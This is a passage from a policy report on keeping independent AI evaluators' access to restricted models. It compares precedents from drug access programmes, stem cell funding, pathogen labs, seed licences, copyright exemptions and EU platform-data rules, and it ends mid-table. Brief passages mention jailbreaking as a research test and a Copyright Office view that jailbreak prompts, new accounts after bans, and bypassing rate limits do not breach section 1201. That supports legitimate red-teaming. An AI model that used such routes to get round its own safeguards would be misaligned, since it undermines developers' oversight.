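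If the developer closes the expert's account, the expert tells the Commission the same day. The Commission has already issued a decision with a deadline and conditions, so it can write to the developer that the closure breaches that decision. If the developer still refuses to restore access, the Commission can send it preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to respond, and then fine it. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A determined developer could hold out for months, but most would probably restore the account before risking 3% of their turnover. If the Commission instead decides it has enough evidence, the expert's work ends and the expert can't object.

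The university team has to start with the developer. It can ask for a written reason, an end date for the review, and a promise to keep the model version the team was using. If the security review is genuine, the code doesn't clearly give the team any right to return. The team has a stronger case if it published a damaging result in February and can show that the closure was retaliation. It can then write to the AI Office, which can raise the matter with the developer but doesn't have to. The Act gives a formal right of complaint to companies that build products on a model, but not to teams that only test it. A court could help if the closure breaks a contract between the team and the developer.

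If the developer closed the accounts because of a US order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, the team would lose access for as long as the order lasted. The Commission could still demand the model, but the developer would break American law by complying. The Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, and the developer could argue that its refusal was neither. The Commission would probably have to negotiate with Washington, as the British government did in the autumn.

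The team could have improved its position before March by copying the code's promises into its agreement with the developer: free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, no retaliation, and a publication delay of no more than 30 business days. The developer would find these terms awkward to refuse because it has already promised them to the Commission, and the team could then enforce them itself.

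## Lessons from medicines and controlled drugs

Access programmes for AI models are only a few years old, so there is little evidence of how well they last over decades. Medicine has a longer record. Since the 1970s, officials in the United States and Canada have let some patients use drugs that almost no one else could legally use, and later officials tried to withdraw several of those permissions.

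### Marijuana for individual patients

Robert Randall had severe glaucoma, which can cause blindness, and found that marijuana relieved it. Police in Washington, DC, arrested him for growing some plants on his patio. He pleaded medical necessity, and a judge dismissed the charges in November 1976, according to BeyondTHC's *Another Side of Poppy Bush*. The government then agreed to supply him with marijuana.

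A small programme grew out of the 1978 settlement of a civil lawsuit over Randall's marijuana supply. It used the investigational new drug application (IND), which companies normally file to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test an unapproved drug on people. Randall's IND covered one patient, and the National Institute on Drug Abuse supplied the marijuana. Congress never voted on the programme, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania noted in *Kuromiya v. United States* (1999) that it didn't meet the FDA's usual conditions for treating patients with an experimental drug.

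The programme began under President Carter and continued through both of Reagan's terms, when fewer than five people a year applied. From 1989 applications rose to as many as 40 a year. Randall's campaign group helped by cutting the time doctors and patients needed for the paperwork from about 50 hours to about 15 minutes, according to Reason's *Weed Out* (1992). The FDA worried that the marijuana would run short and in 1991 asked the Public Health Service for advice. James Mason, the assistant secretary for health, answered that the programme had yielded little or no useful data, that wide medical use of marijuana was bad policy and bad medicine, and that the government might lack the legal authority to supply it this way. On 4 March 1992 Louis Sullivan, President George H. W. Bush's health secretary, approved Mason's plan to admit no new patients.

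Thirteen patients were receiving marijuana at the time, and the government kept supplying them while encouraging their doctors to try something else. Mason expected the government to get out of the business "by attrition", as patients died or left. People with pending applications got nothing, and neither did some whose applications had been approved. ProCon, a website that collects arguments on public controversies, quotes an account that officials cancelled 27 approvals before any marijuana arrived.

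About 160 people sued, arguing that the government couldn't constitutionally supply a few patients and refuse others who were just as ill. In March 1999 the federal district court for eastern Pennsylvania threw out most of their case, including the claim that patients have a right to choose a treatment that the criminal law forbids. But Judge Marvin Katz wanted to know why the government treated the two groups differently. In December he accepted its explanation that the existing patients had relied on the drug for years and that stopping it abruptly might harm them. He called the arrangement "somewhat strange" but found it rational, which was all the law required. Eight patients were left by then, and seven a few years later.

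Judge Katz decided that the government was allowed to spare existing users, not that it had to. Nobody has tested whether the 13 could have forced the government to keep supplying them. They kept their marijuana because officials chose to protect what are known in US administrative law as reliance interests.

### Insite in Vancouver

Canada's drug law makes it a crime to possess heroin, but section 56 of the Controlled Drugs and Substances Act lets the health minister exempt any person or group for a medical or scientific purpose, or in the public interest. In September 2003 a Liberal government used this power to exempt Insite, a clinic in a poor district of Vancouver, for three years. Clients inject drugs they bring with them, and nurses step in if someone overdoses. Without the exemption, police could have arrested people for possession inside the clinic.

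The Conservatives took office in early 2006, a few months before the exemption ran out. Their health minister, Tony Clement, extended it to the end of 2007 and then to June 2008 rather than close Insite at once, as Ward recounts in *Canada (A.G.) v. PHS Community Services Society*. Such short extensions let a government avoid openly refusing, but the people who depend on them can't plan.

Insite's operator, the non-profit PHS Community Services Society, and two of its clients went to court in 2007 without waiting for a refusal. In May 2008, a month before the last extension expired, a judge in British Columbia ruled for them and let the clinic stay open. The government appealed, lost in 2010, and appealed again. For more than three years, Insite operated under a court order, without ministerial permission.

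On 30 September 2011, all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the government in *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. PHS Community Services Society*. They held that the drug law was valid because the minister could grant exemptions from it, but that his decisions on exemptions had to respect section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects life, liberty and security of the person. The evidence showed that Insite saved lives without making the neighbourhood less safe, so refusing the exemption was arbitrary, and the harm was out of all proportion to any benefit from a uniform stance on drugs. Because sending the decision back to the minister would have put lives at risk in the meantime, the court ordered him to grant the exemption immediately.

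The order settled Insite's case, but Parliament could still change the requirements for all applicants. In 2015 the Conservative majority passed the Respect for Communities Act, which required applicants to supply 26 kinds of information, including the views of the local police, and allowed exemptions only in exceptional circumstances. Sites seeking to renew an exemption also had to report any change in local crime. Insite continued to receive exemptions. Montreal applied for its first sites that year and waited until 2017 for approval.

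The Liberals won the October 2015 election. In March 2016 Health Canada, the federal health department, gave Insite a four-year exemption. In May 2017 Parliament replaced the 26 requirements with five factors taken from the Supreme Court's judgment. Dozens of sites opened over the next few years.

### Heroin after the SALOME trial

The Study to Assess Longer-term Opioid Medication Effectiveness (SALOME) started in Vancouver in 2011. Its 202 participants had severe opioid addiction that methadone, the usual treatment, hadn't resolved. Researchers gave some of them injections of pharmaceutical heroin and others injections of hydromorphone, a licensed painkiller, to see whether hydromorphone worked as well. Participants could stay in the study only for a limited time. One of them, David Murray, had also taken part in an earlier heroin trial, and he went back to street heroin after both.

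Doctors at Providence Health Care, the hospital group that ran the trial, asked Health Canada to let former participants have pharmaceutical heroin through its Special Access Programme. The programme lets a doctor get an unlicensed drug for a named patient in an emergency. The Supreme Court of British Columbia described what happened next in *Providence Health Care Society v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2014). On 20 September 2013 officials approved a 90-day supply for 16 of 36 applicants. The same day the health minister, Rona Ambrose, said that her officials had violated "the spirit and intent" of the programme. A week later officials approved five more patients. On 2 October the cabinet issued regulations that barred the programme from authorising heroin.

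Without any change of government, a minister overruled civil servants who had applied the existing rules. She needed only 12 days because the cabinet can make regulations without a vote in Parliament.

The ban wasn't retroactive, so the 21 approvals remained valid, but the patients still got no heroin. Global News' *Judge allows prescription heroin injunction* reports that a letter of authorisation allows a company to sell a drug but doesn't oblige it to, and that the supplier wanted the legal questions cleared up first. Almat, the only private dealer licensed to import heroin, spent weeks talking to regulators. In January 2014, after the 90 days had passed, it told Providence it couldn't help.

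Providence and five patients sued. On 29 May 2014 Chief Justice Christopher Hinkson granted an interlocutory injunction, a temporary order that applies until a full trial. He asked three questions:

- Was there a serious legal issue to try? The government conceded that the claims weren't frivolous.
- Would the patients suffer harm that money couldn't repair? They risked fatal overdoses and infections from street heroin.
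- Who would suffer more from the wrong interim decision? Exempting a small group would do the government no material harm.

He therefore exempted SALOME participants from the ban if other treatments had failed them and their doctors applied. He refused to order the government to issue permits or have the drug delivered, because that would have left the patients better off than if the ban had never existed. Such an order would also have interfered with other controls. Every shipment needs its own import permit, and Canada has to keep its heroin imports within a yearly estimate that an international board monitors, which was 17.3 kg for 2014.

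The first shipment reached the clinic that November, 14 months after the first approvals. The Independent reported that Health Canada had authorised 120 people, of whom 26 had been in an earlier trial. People with the same illness who had never joined the trial still had no access. In September 2016, the Liberal cabinet amended the regulations so that any doctor could once again apply.

SALOME's results, published earlier that year, suggested that injectable hydromorphone worked about as well as heroin. This gave patients a legal substitute that didn't depend on special permission. Researchers who test a restricted model alongside an open one gain similar protection against losing access, as far as the open model can answer their question.

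### Expanded access to unapproved medicines

Outside the marijuana programme, seriously ill Americans can apply for drugs that are still in trials. The FDA calls this expanded access, and its present rules took effect in October 2009. They are regulations, which are slower to repeal than the informal practice that supplied Randall, and they have outlasted three changes of president. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the government's online copy, sets out what the FDA must find before it agrees:

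1. The patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no comparable or satisfactory alternative.
2. The possible benefit justifies the possible risks, which are not unreasonable for that disease.
3. Supplying the drug won't interfere with the trials that could lead to its approval.

The FDA has separate routes for single patients, medium-sized groups and large groups. In an emergency it can authorise treatment by telephone, and the doctor sends the paperwork afterwards. A single patient normally gets one course of treatment for a stated period unless the FDA expressly allows more.

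The manufacturer also has to agree, and the FDA can't force it to. A company may have too little of the drug or may fear that a death outside its trials will delay approval. Supplying patients also adds work because, according to FDA's *Expanded Access*, the company has to report safety problems to the regulator. The government's audit office found that the FDA allowed 99% of the nearly 5,800 requests it received between 2012 and 2015. That figure is a poor measure of how easily patients get drugs, because requests rarely reached the FDA if the manufacturer had refused. In 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets some patients skip the FDA, but they still need the company's consent.

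In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that dying patients have no constitutional right to drugs that the FDA hasn't approved. The FDA's guidance on expanded access also states that it does not "establish any rights for any person".

Patients have done better when the company itself had made a promise. In *Dahl v. HEM Pharmaceuticals* (1993), people with chronic fatigue syndrome had joined a placebo-controlled trial on the promise of a year's free supply of the drug afterwards. When the company refused to provide it, a federal appeals court held that the patients had accepted its offer by completing the trial, and upheld an order to supply them. In *Abney v. Amgen* (2006), Amgen stopped a trial of an experimental Parkinson's drug over doubts about its safety and effectiveness, although the patients believed it was helping them.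 They relied on a consent form from university researchers, but the court held that the researchers hadn't been acting for Amgen when they signed it.

Researchers can use both rulings more directly than anything the marijuana patients won, because the rulings depend on contract rather than illness. A research group that gets access through a university partnership or a developer's testing contractor should check that the developer itself has signed the promise.

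### Clinical holds

The FDA can also stop a trial or a treatment programme with an order called a clinical hold. No new patients may start the drug, and those already taking it must normally stop too, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. A hold is therefore harsher on existing users than the 1992 closure was.

However, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the company before ordering a hold. It must explain the hold in writing within 30 days. Once the company has replied fully to every point, the FDA has 30 days to answer. A company that disagrees can ask for a review.

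The US Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic had none of these features, although it was meant to address an arguably similar danger, that a product already in use might prove unsafe. Commerce could have explained its decision to Anthropic in private, as the FDA does with companies when it faces a related problem. Officials sometimes argue that explaining a security decision would help an attacker, but Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak. Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens also have a formal process for revocation and appeal.

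### Post-trial access

Since 2000, the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, has addressed what participants should get when a trial ends, the problem Murray faced after each of his trials. The 2013 version asked sponsors, researchers and governments to plan before a trial begins so that every participant who still needs a treatment that proved beneficial can have it. Under the 2024 version, sponsors and researchers must make the arrangements, an ethics committee must approve any exception, and participants must be told the details before they consent.

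The declaration isn't a treaty, and a patient can't sue under it. Its force comes from ethics committees, which can refuse to approve a trial, and from the few countries that have written similar duties into their own rules. Even in those countries, sponsors and regulators argue over how long the duty lasts and who pays.

Doctors usually justify post-trial access by reciprocity, since participants took risks and others will benefit from the results. External evaluators have a weaker claim of the same kind, because they don't risk their health and some of them get paid. But they spend months on work that makes the developer's product safer and lets the developer tell the public that outsiders checked it. Reciprocity therefore supports a modest request for enough access after the project to check whether the developer fixed the flaws they reported.

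A drug company has most reason to promise continued supply before a trial, while it still needs volunteers. An AI developer likewise has most to gain from being generous before the evaluator starts work, so the initial agreement should specify what access will remain when the work ends. This applies even if evaluators don't have the same moral claim to continued access as trial volunteers.

### How far patients' claims carry over to researchers

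The Insite and SALOME plaintiffs won because interruption could kill them. A researcher who loses access to a model loses months of work, perhaps a doctorate. That may still count as harm that money can't repair, since nobody can price an unfinished experiment. Hinkson's second question might therefore be less of an obstacle than it looks. The first would be harder, because section 7 of the Charter protects people's lives and safety and doesn't obviously extend to their research. Academics might appeal to freedom of expression, but that right mainly protects them from punishment for what they say. It has seldom given anyone access to something that a private owner wants to keep closed.

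The government also has a stronger argument against a researcher's claim than it had against SALOME's participants. Nurses watched the participants inject, so little heroin could leave the clinic, but someone who steals the login to a model that writes working exploits could attack thousands of computers before anyone notices. A judge deciding which side a wrong interim order would harm more might well side with the government.

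Both Canadian cases were brought against the state. The Charter doesn't bind private companies, and no American patient has a constitutional claim against a drug maker that refuses to supply. If a developer closes an account for reasons of its own, constitutional law doesn't protect the researcher, who can rely only on the agreement.

The marijuana patients are a closer match for laboratories than they first appear, because they had no recognised right to the drug but kept receiving it. Officials accepted that the patients had arranged their lives around the supply. A laboratory can make the same argument to a developer or an agency, although having hired two people and begun a three-year study will move officials less than the prospect of a patient going blind.

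Drugs also differ from hosted models in practice, because a patient with a month's supply keeps it when the programme closes and has that month to find a lawyer or another treatment. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 everywhere within hours of the government's letter. Patients still depend on the next shipment, though, and at the Vancouver clinic the first one came 14 months after the first approvals. Insite's clients are perhaps closer to the users of a hosted model, since closing the site would have ended the service that day. Suing before the exemption expired protected them, because a judge could still prevent the closure.

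Researchers who use a hosted model have no equivalent of a patient's remaining tablets. A short wind-down period during which queries still work would serve the same purpose.

### Why existing users did better than applicants

In the marijuana, Insite and SALOME cases, existing users kept or regained access while applicants were turned away. Similarly, when the Canadian government tried in 2014 to stop medical cannabis users growing their own, a Federal Court judge let people who already held licences continue until trial (*Allard v. Canada*).

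Officials and judges had reasons to treat existing users and new applicants differently. Cutting someone off visibly harms a person the government can name, whereas refusing an applicant leaves that person as they were. The cost of sparing existing users is also known and usually falls over time. And courts making temporary orders prefer to keep things as they were before the dispute, as Hinkson did. These reasons don't depend on the users being ill, so they should apply fairly well to AI models. OpenAI, for example, let earlier holders of its free academic subscriptions keep their terms when it cut the offer for newcomers.

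Grandfathering fails in an emergency. A clinical hold normally stops treatment for existing patients, and the June 2026 directive shut out every Fable 5 user, including long-standing ones. Officials who think a product is an immediate danger have little reason to exempt its heaviest users. Grandfathering protects people when a government or developer dislikes a programme or finds it too expensive, as in 1992.

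Protection for existing users also covers only people who have already started. The 27 people with approved applications for marijuana were in the same position as those who had never applied, and the 21 heroin approvals expired unused. A researcher who gets access to a restricted model should start using it as soon as possible, even if only for a small pilot experiment, and the agreement can define them as an existing user from the date it is signed.

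It also matters whether permission belongs to a person or a site. Each marijuana approval covered one patient and ended with that patient, so the programme shrank from 13 people to seven in about a decade. Insite's exemption covered the site, so new clients could use it every day. A university group is more like Insite, because its students graduate and its staff move on. If its access is tied to named individuals, a promise to protect existing users may cover nobody after three or four years. It is safer to give access to the laboratory or the project and let the laboratory replace people who leave with others who pass the same checks.

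Developers retire models, a problem the patients never had, since the government could go on supplying much the same marijuana for decades. A grandfathering clause for a model therefore offers little protection unless it specifies how long the developer will keep that version running, and whether the protected users move to its successor or lose access when it is retired.

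## Lessons from cell lines, pathogens, seeds, software and platform data

Permission to use an existing embryonic stem cell line can stay useful long after a government stops approving new ones. A line is a colony of cells that can keep dividing in the laboratory for years, whereas a patient who keeps permission to use a restricted drug still needs a new supply every month.

### Embryonic stem cells

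Making an embryonic stem cell line destroys an embryo a few days old. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on lines that existed that evening. Officials counted more than 60 such lines, but researchers could eventually obtain only 21. The policy restricted only federal funding, so laboratories could still make new lines with private or state money. In 2004 Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research.

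President Obama reversed the policy with an executive order on 9 March 2009. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the government's medical research, then wrote guidelines that let it approve lines from embryos left over after fertility treatment. The guidelines covered many more lines, but NIH had to review the old ones again, and it did not approve H9, one of the most widely used, until April 2010. Scientists planning new projects on H9 had to wait even though the rules were now more generous. If an AI developer relaunches its access programme, researchers have the same reason to ask that earlier approvals carry over.

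Since 1996 Congress has barred federal spending on research that destroys embryos. NIH read the ban as covering the work of creating an embryonic stem cell line but not later research on its cells. Two scientists who worked on adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, sued to stop NIH from funding that later research. An appeals court let them sue because they competed for the same grants, and on 23 August 2010 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, blocked the funding while the case went on.

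NIH told its own scientists to stop their experiments. Outside researchers who had already received the year's money could keep spending it, but NIH could not renew 22 projects, worth about $54 million, that were due for their next payment in September. The appeals court suspended Lamberth's order on 9 September, after 17 days, and overturned it the following April. The lawsuit lasted until January 2013, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

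Two competitors managed to interrupt the research even though neither the president nor NIH wanted to stop it. A laboratory that a government leaves out of an AI access programme could try something similar, but it would need to find a law the programme breaks. Money paid in advance protected researchers in 2010, which is another reason for an evaluator to ask for its full funding at the start.

In January 2026 NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines. NIH quotes its director, Jay Bhattacharya, describing the pause as temporary while the agency asks the public how useful the cells still are. Researchers with NIH funding may continue to use lines already on its registry, according to HHS's *NIH Proposes Embryonic Stem Cell Research Shift to Put Patients First* (2026). But the title of NIH's *Supplemental Information for Guide Notice NOT-OD-26-031* (2026) mentions both the pause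 and a request for ideas on "reducing reliance" on the cells, so it would be unwise to plan a project around a new line.

Researchers who used fetal tissue fared worse. *Washington Update*, published by FASEB, a federation of biology societies, reports that one day before the pause, NIH banned the use of its funds for research on tissue from elective abortions. The ban took effect immediately in NIH's own laboratories and others it funds. Because the ban covered the use of funds, earlier approval did not protect researchers.

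Funding for this work had already stopped and restarted. Scientific American reports that in 2020 a review board rejected almost every proposal that had already won approval, and that the Biden administration lifted the restrictions in 2021. Bhattacharya partly justified the 2026 ban by citing the sharp fall in such research since 2019, but one researcher told the magazine that the earlier restrictions had caused the fall. A developer could similarly cite low demand as a reason to close a programme whose short terms had put researchers off.

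### Dangerous pathogens

An American laboratory has to register with the government before it can hold a "select agent", a listed pathogen or toxin that could do severe harm, such as anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus. The health and agriculture departments run the scheme together. A registration lasts at most three years, and the FBI checks each person who will have access.

The health department can suspend or revoke a registration on these grounds, as the Code of Federal Regulations sets out:

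- The laboratory, its responsible official or its owner belongs to a category of people whom criminal law bars from handling the agents.
- Law enforcement or intelligence officials reasonably suspect one of them of a terrorist crime, of involvement with a violent organisation, or of acting for a foreign power.
- The laboratory does not meet the scheme's requirements.
- The department decides that it has to act to protect public health and safety.

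The last ground is broad enough to cover almost any serious worry, so the laboratory's protection comes mostly from the procedure. Once the department suspends or revokes the registration, the laboratory must immediately stop all work with the agents concerned, secure them, and follow instructions on what to do with them. It has 30 calendar days to appeal in writing, stating the facts it relies on. A person whose access the department has refused, limited or revoked has 180 days, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review*. The health secretary's decision on the appeal is final, so the laboratory can then go to court.

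Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a revocation stays in force during an appeal until the final decision. The secretary who decides the appeal heads the department that issued the order, so the first independent review comes from a judge. A laboratory that has followed the rules could therefore lose months of work. However, it receives a formal order based on limited grounds, which it can dispute through a known appeal process.

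In July 2019 health officials suspended work at the US Army's main infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, partly because of problems with how it decontaminated waste water. They let some research restart that November and lifted the remaining restrictions the following spring. Full recovery took about eight months, which suggests that a right to resume work does little to help a short project unless the reviewers also have a deadline.

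The Federal Select Agent Program reserves revocation for the most serious cases and for laboratories that repeatedly fail to comply. During a suspension, a laboratory may be able to keep its frozen samples in locked storage and use them again later.

A suspension at one institution also leaves the others working, and a scientist with a collaborator at another registered laboratory may be able to continue there. Anthropic's pause in July 2026 would have shut out the collaborator too. The only substitute is another developer's model, which doesn't help if the research question is about the first developer's model.

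### Genetically modified seeds

In the 2000s, buyers of genetically modified seed in the United States and Canada had to agree not to use it for research, under an agreement described on a tag on every bag. Before that, according to *Conducting public-sector research on commercialized transgenic seed* (Sappington, Ostlie and colleagues, 2010), a scientist at a public institution could buy any seed, pesticide or machine on the market and test it without asking the maker. By 2008 more than half of US corn contained a gene that made the plant toxic to certain insects, so the ban covered much of what public-sector crop scientists were supposed to study.

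The companies imposed the ban because they had spent heavily on the seeds and feared that competitors would copy them. Some campaigners also wanted to discredit the crops and would have welcomed a badly designed study. The companies therefore preferred to decide who did research and how.

Seed companies could withdraw the permission they gave scientists to study their products. According to The New York Times' *Crop Scientists Say Biotechnology Seed Companies Are Thwarting Research*, Ken Ostlie, an entomologist at the University of Minnesota, had to stop a study of corn and rootworms when Syngenta withdrew its consent. Comparing several companies' seeds was even harder, because each company could pull its product out if the results looked bad. Scientists also needed new permission to follow up unexpected findings. Universities often refused to start experiments that a company could interrupt,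 and researchers hesitated to propose them in grant applications.

Scientific American's *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?* quotes Elson Shields of Cornell University, who complained of "selective denials and permissions" that depended on how friendly a scientist seemed. Evaluators invited by an AI developer also risk being denied access for seeming unfriendly, and this may be hard to prove because the developer can always cite limited staff or space.

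In February 2009, 24 corn insect scientists from 17 states told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates these crops, that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions". They withheld their names from the public record because nearly all of them needed the companies' cooperation. The complaint probably succeeded partly because it went to the agency that relied on their data, and the companies needed that agency to trust research on their products.

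That June, the American Seed Trade Association brought together company representatives and scientists in Ames, Iowa. They drafted principles that distinguish research companies should allow from research the principles do not cover. Two industry bodies approved the principles in September.

| Research that companies should allow | Research the principles leave out |
|---|---|
| Comparing yields, and how well different products work | Breeding from the plants |
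| Testing composition, such as oil content | Reverse engineering the patented traits |
| Feeding studies and other end uses | Developing tests that detect the traits |
| Effects on pests, including resistance | Modifying or improving the traits |
| Effects on the environment | Detecting the traits by non-commercial methods |

The scientists wanted the companies to remove the research ban from the tags on seed bags, but the companies refused. Instead, each company would sign a multi-year agreement with a university, overriding the tag for everyone who worked at the university. Scientists could then buy seed and do most kinds of research without asking again.

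Sappington and colleagues, including Ostlie, were hopeful but saw weaknesses. Antitrust law prevented the association from requiring its members to adopt the principles. If even one company stayed out, researchers might be unable to compare all the products on the market. The wording was also ambiguous. Two large companies soon said informally that scientists were allowed to breed colonies of resistant insects, while two others said they were not.

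Blanket licences didn't fully solve the problem of independence either, because they were still agreements with companies. The EPA had excluded some of the most experienced scientists from its advisory panels because their agreements with seed companies looked like ties to the industry. AI evaluators face a similar problem when the European Commission weighs their contracts with developers before appointing experts under the AI Act.

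Monsanto and other large companies later signed academic research licences with many American universities. Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (May 2010) reported that Monsanto had made concessions but that researchers still found the industry reluctant to allow independent analysis. In 2011 entomologists at Iowa State University reported that rootworms in some Iowa fields had become resistant to a toxin in Monsanto's corn. A company might have blocked a result like this, but the paper doesn't prove that the licences made it possible, since some companies had agreed to resistance research before.

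A university could ask an AI developer for an agreement like this. The developer would list the tests that staff may run on any model it sells, such as jailbreaking it, measuring bias or comparing it with a rival, and the agreement would override the usage policy for those tests. It would still prohibit copying the model's architecture or training a competing system. The agreement would help holders of research credits, who currently get no exemption from the policy, and would automatically cover students and new staff.

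### Security research under copyright law

Copyright protects the software inside a car or a voting machine, and manufacturers often lock it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, generally makes it unlawful to break such a lock, even for an owner looking for security flaws. The law has some permanent exceptions, but the one for security testing is narrow. Congress also told the Librarian of Congress to consider temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

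The Librarian of Congress adopted an exemption for good-faith security research in 2015. It covered consumer devices, vehicles and some medical devices, but most of it took effect a year later. The Librarian extended it to any lawfully acquired device in 2018, and in 2021 dropped a condition that denied protection to researchers who broke any other law. Nobody opposed its renewal in 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024).

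The security research exemption is due for renewal again and is listed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says the Register intends to recommend all but one of the existing exemptions for October 2027 to October 2030. If the Librarian renews the security research exemption, it will have covered 15 years in terms of no more than three years each.

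To renew an exemption, supporters file a short petition explaining from personal knowledge why people still need it. If nobody objects with a good reason, the Register recommends it again without a full hearing. The office first used this procedure in 2017 and found no meaningful opposition to any existing exemption (U.S. Copyright Office, 2017). Anyone who wants to widen an exemption has to file a separate petition with new evidence, so a failed attempt doesn't endanger what researchers already have. In 2024 the Register rejected a group's proposed rewording of an exemption for non-commercial videos but still recommended renewing the existing text.

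An access agreement could copy this separation. If the developer refused the evaluator's request for deeper access, the existing access would still renew on its old terms.

Even a well-supported exemption needs someone to petition for its renewal. In 2021 the Librarian of Congress let players with disabilities bypass digital locks that stopped them using alternative controllers for video games. The Register of Copyrights thought the case so strong that she urged Congress to make the exemption permanent. Nobody petitioned to renew it in 2024, and she concluded that the rules did not allow her to recommend renewing it. Every holder of special access needs a named person responsible for the renewal date.

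Opponents can also make renewal harder. In 2024 three organisations objected to the exemption for repairing medical devices, and the Register recommended renewing it anyway. That June a federal appeals court had allowed trade groups for device makers to challenge the exemption under ordinary administrative law. In the current round the Copyright Office found their opposition meaningful, so supporters must prove the case for the exemption again, with deadlines for evidence and argument from December 2026 to March 2027.

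AI researchers asked for their own exemption from section 1201 in the 2024 round so they could study whether generative systems produce biased, sexually explicit or infringing material. They argued that the section might forbid them to bypass account controls and other safeguards. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency supported an exemption and believed that some prompts might break the law. Opponents called the request premature and too broad.

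The Register recommended refusing the proposed exemption for AI security research, and the Librarian agreed. The Register accepted that the research was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change. "It simply is not within the scope of 1201", the Copyright Office's Suzy Wilson said, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

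Some researchers still saw a benefit. Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that, in the office's view, researchers don't break section 1201 merely by using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban or getting round a limit on the number of requests. The centre was close to the campaign and had reason to find some good in the result, but it also warned that the office's reasoning is not a safe harbour. A developer could still act against researchers under its contract or computer crime law.

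The refusal also shows that such an exemption could do little for access to hosted models. Someone who owns a voting machine can open it at home, but the developer of a hosted model can close a researcher's account. Legal permission to bypass digital locks is most useful to researchers who already have the weights.

### Data from online platforms

Social media companies used to share data with academics voluntarily. From January 2021, Twitter let approved academics search its full archive for free. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it gave a week's notice that it would end free access to its data. The change was delayed, but by the summer academics had lost their free access, and large-scale access reportedly cost at least $42,000 a month.

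Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave more notice when it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which public posts were spreading. It announced the closure in March 2024 and shut the tool that August, less than three months before the US presidential election. Academics and non-profit researchers could apply to use a replacement, the Meta Content Library, but most journalists could not.

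European researchers now have a legal claim to data from these companies. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply directly to the company for public data, such as posts and share counts. For the company's internal data, a regulator has to approve them as "vetted researchers". Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells them in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would be enough.

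The European Commission says its detailed rules for this second route build on practices that platforms had set up voluntarily. A request goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator and shows a link to a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, the source of funding, and the ability to keep the data secure. The project must concern risks to the EU as a whole, and the researcher must promise to publish the results free of charge.
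2. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides whether to approve the researcher. Many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.
3. The regulator sends the platform a reasoned request with a deadline.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it has to propose an alternative.
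5. The regulator decides within another 15 days whether to change the request.

A platform cannot lawfully end a researcher's access itself. If it thinks the researcher no longer meets the conditions, it can tell the regulator, which may investigate. Before ending access, the regulator must let the researcher respond to its findings. Medical and AI access programmes rarely allow this. It is easier to allow with platform data because a few more weeks of access to a dataset seldom puts anyone in immediate danger.

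Researchers waited a long time for these rights. The Commission published its detailed rules in July 2025 (European Commission, *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025), and vetted researchers could apply from 29 October 2025 (RPC, a law firm, *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules*, 2026). Medienrat (2025), a Belgian media regulator, said that day that national regulators would begin assessing the first applications. In May 2026, national regulators and the Commission met the platforms to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026), more than three years after Twitter announced the end of free access. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) also found significant legal, technical and organisational barriers.

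The first enforcement concerned public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get such data. That December it fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million for three breaches, including failing to give researchers access. These decisions address obstruction of researchers in general, so a particular team may still have to wait for its data.

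Researchers have also gone to court themselves. In February 2025 a court in Berlin ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, public data about the upcoming German election. The order was lifted after a later hearing, but before the Act no researcher could have brought such a case over CrowdTangle, because Meta had no obligation to provide the tool to anyone.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to platform data but no right to query restricted AI models. The EU's AI Act reserves that right for the Commission and the experts it appoints. The Article 40 procedure would suit AI models in several respects, because a regulator vets the researchers and a company that objects on security grounds must offer an alternative. The delay before Article 40 took effect is a reason for researchers to negotiate contracts now, even if they expect a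 better law.

### The five arrangements compared

Researchers who rely on the copyright exemption or Article 40 can argue their case before they lose access. Those who work with stem cells or pathogens usually have to stop first and object afterwards, and seed researchers' rights depend on their contracts.

| Access to | Instrument | Who can end it | Notice | Appeal | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
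| Embryonic stem cells | Presidential policy and NIH guidelines | The president, NIH or a court | None required; the 2026 pause was immediate | Lawsuit | Approved lines remain usable, but NIH has paused new ones |
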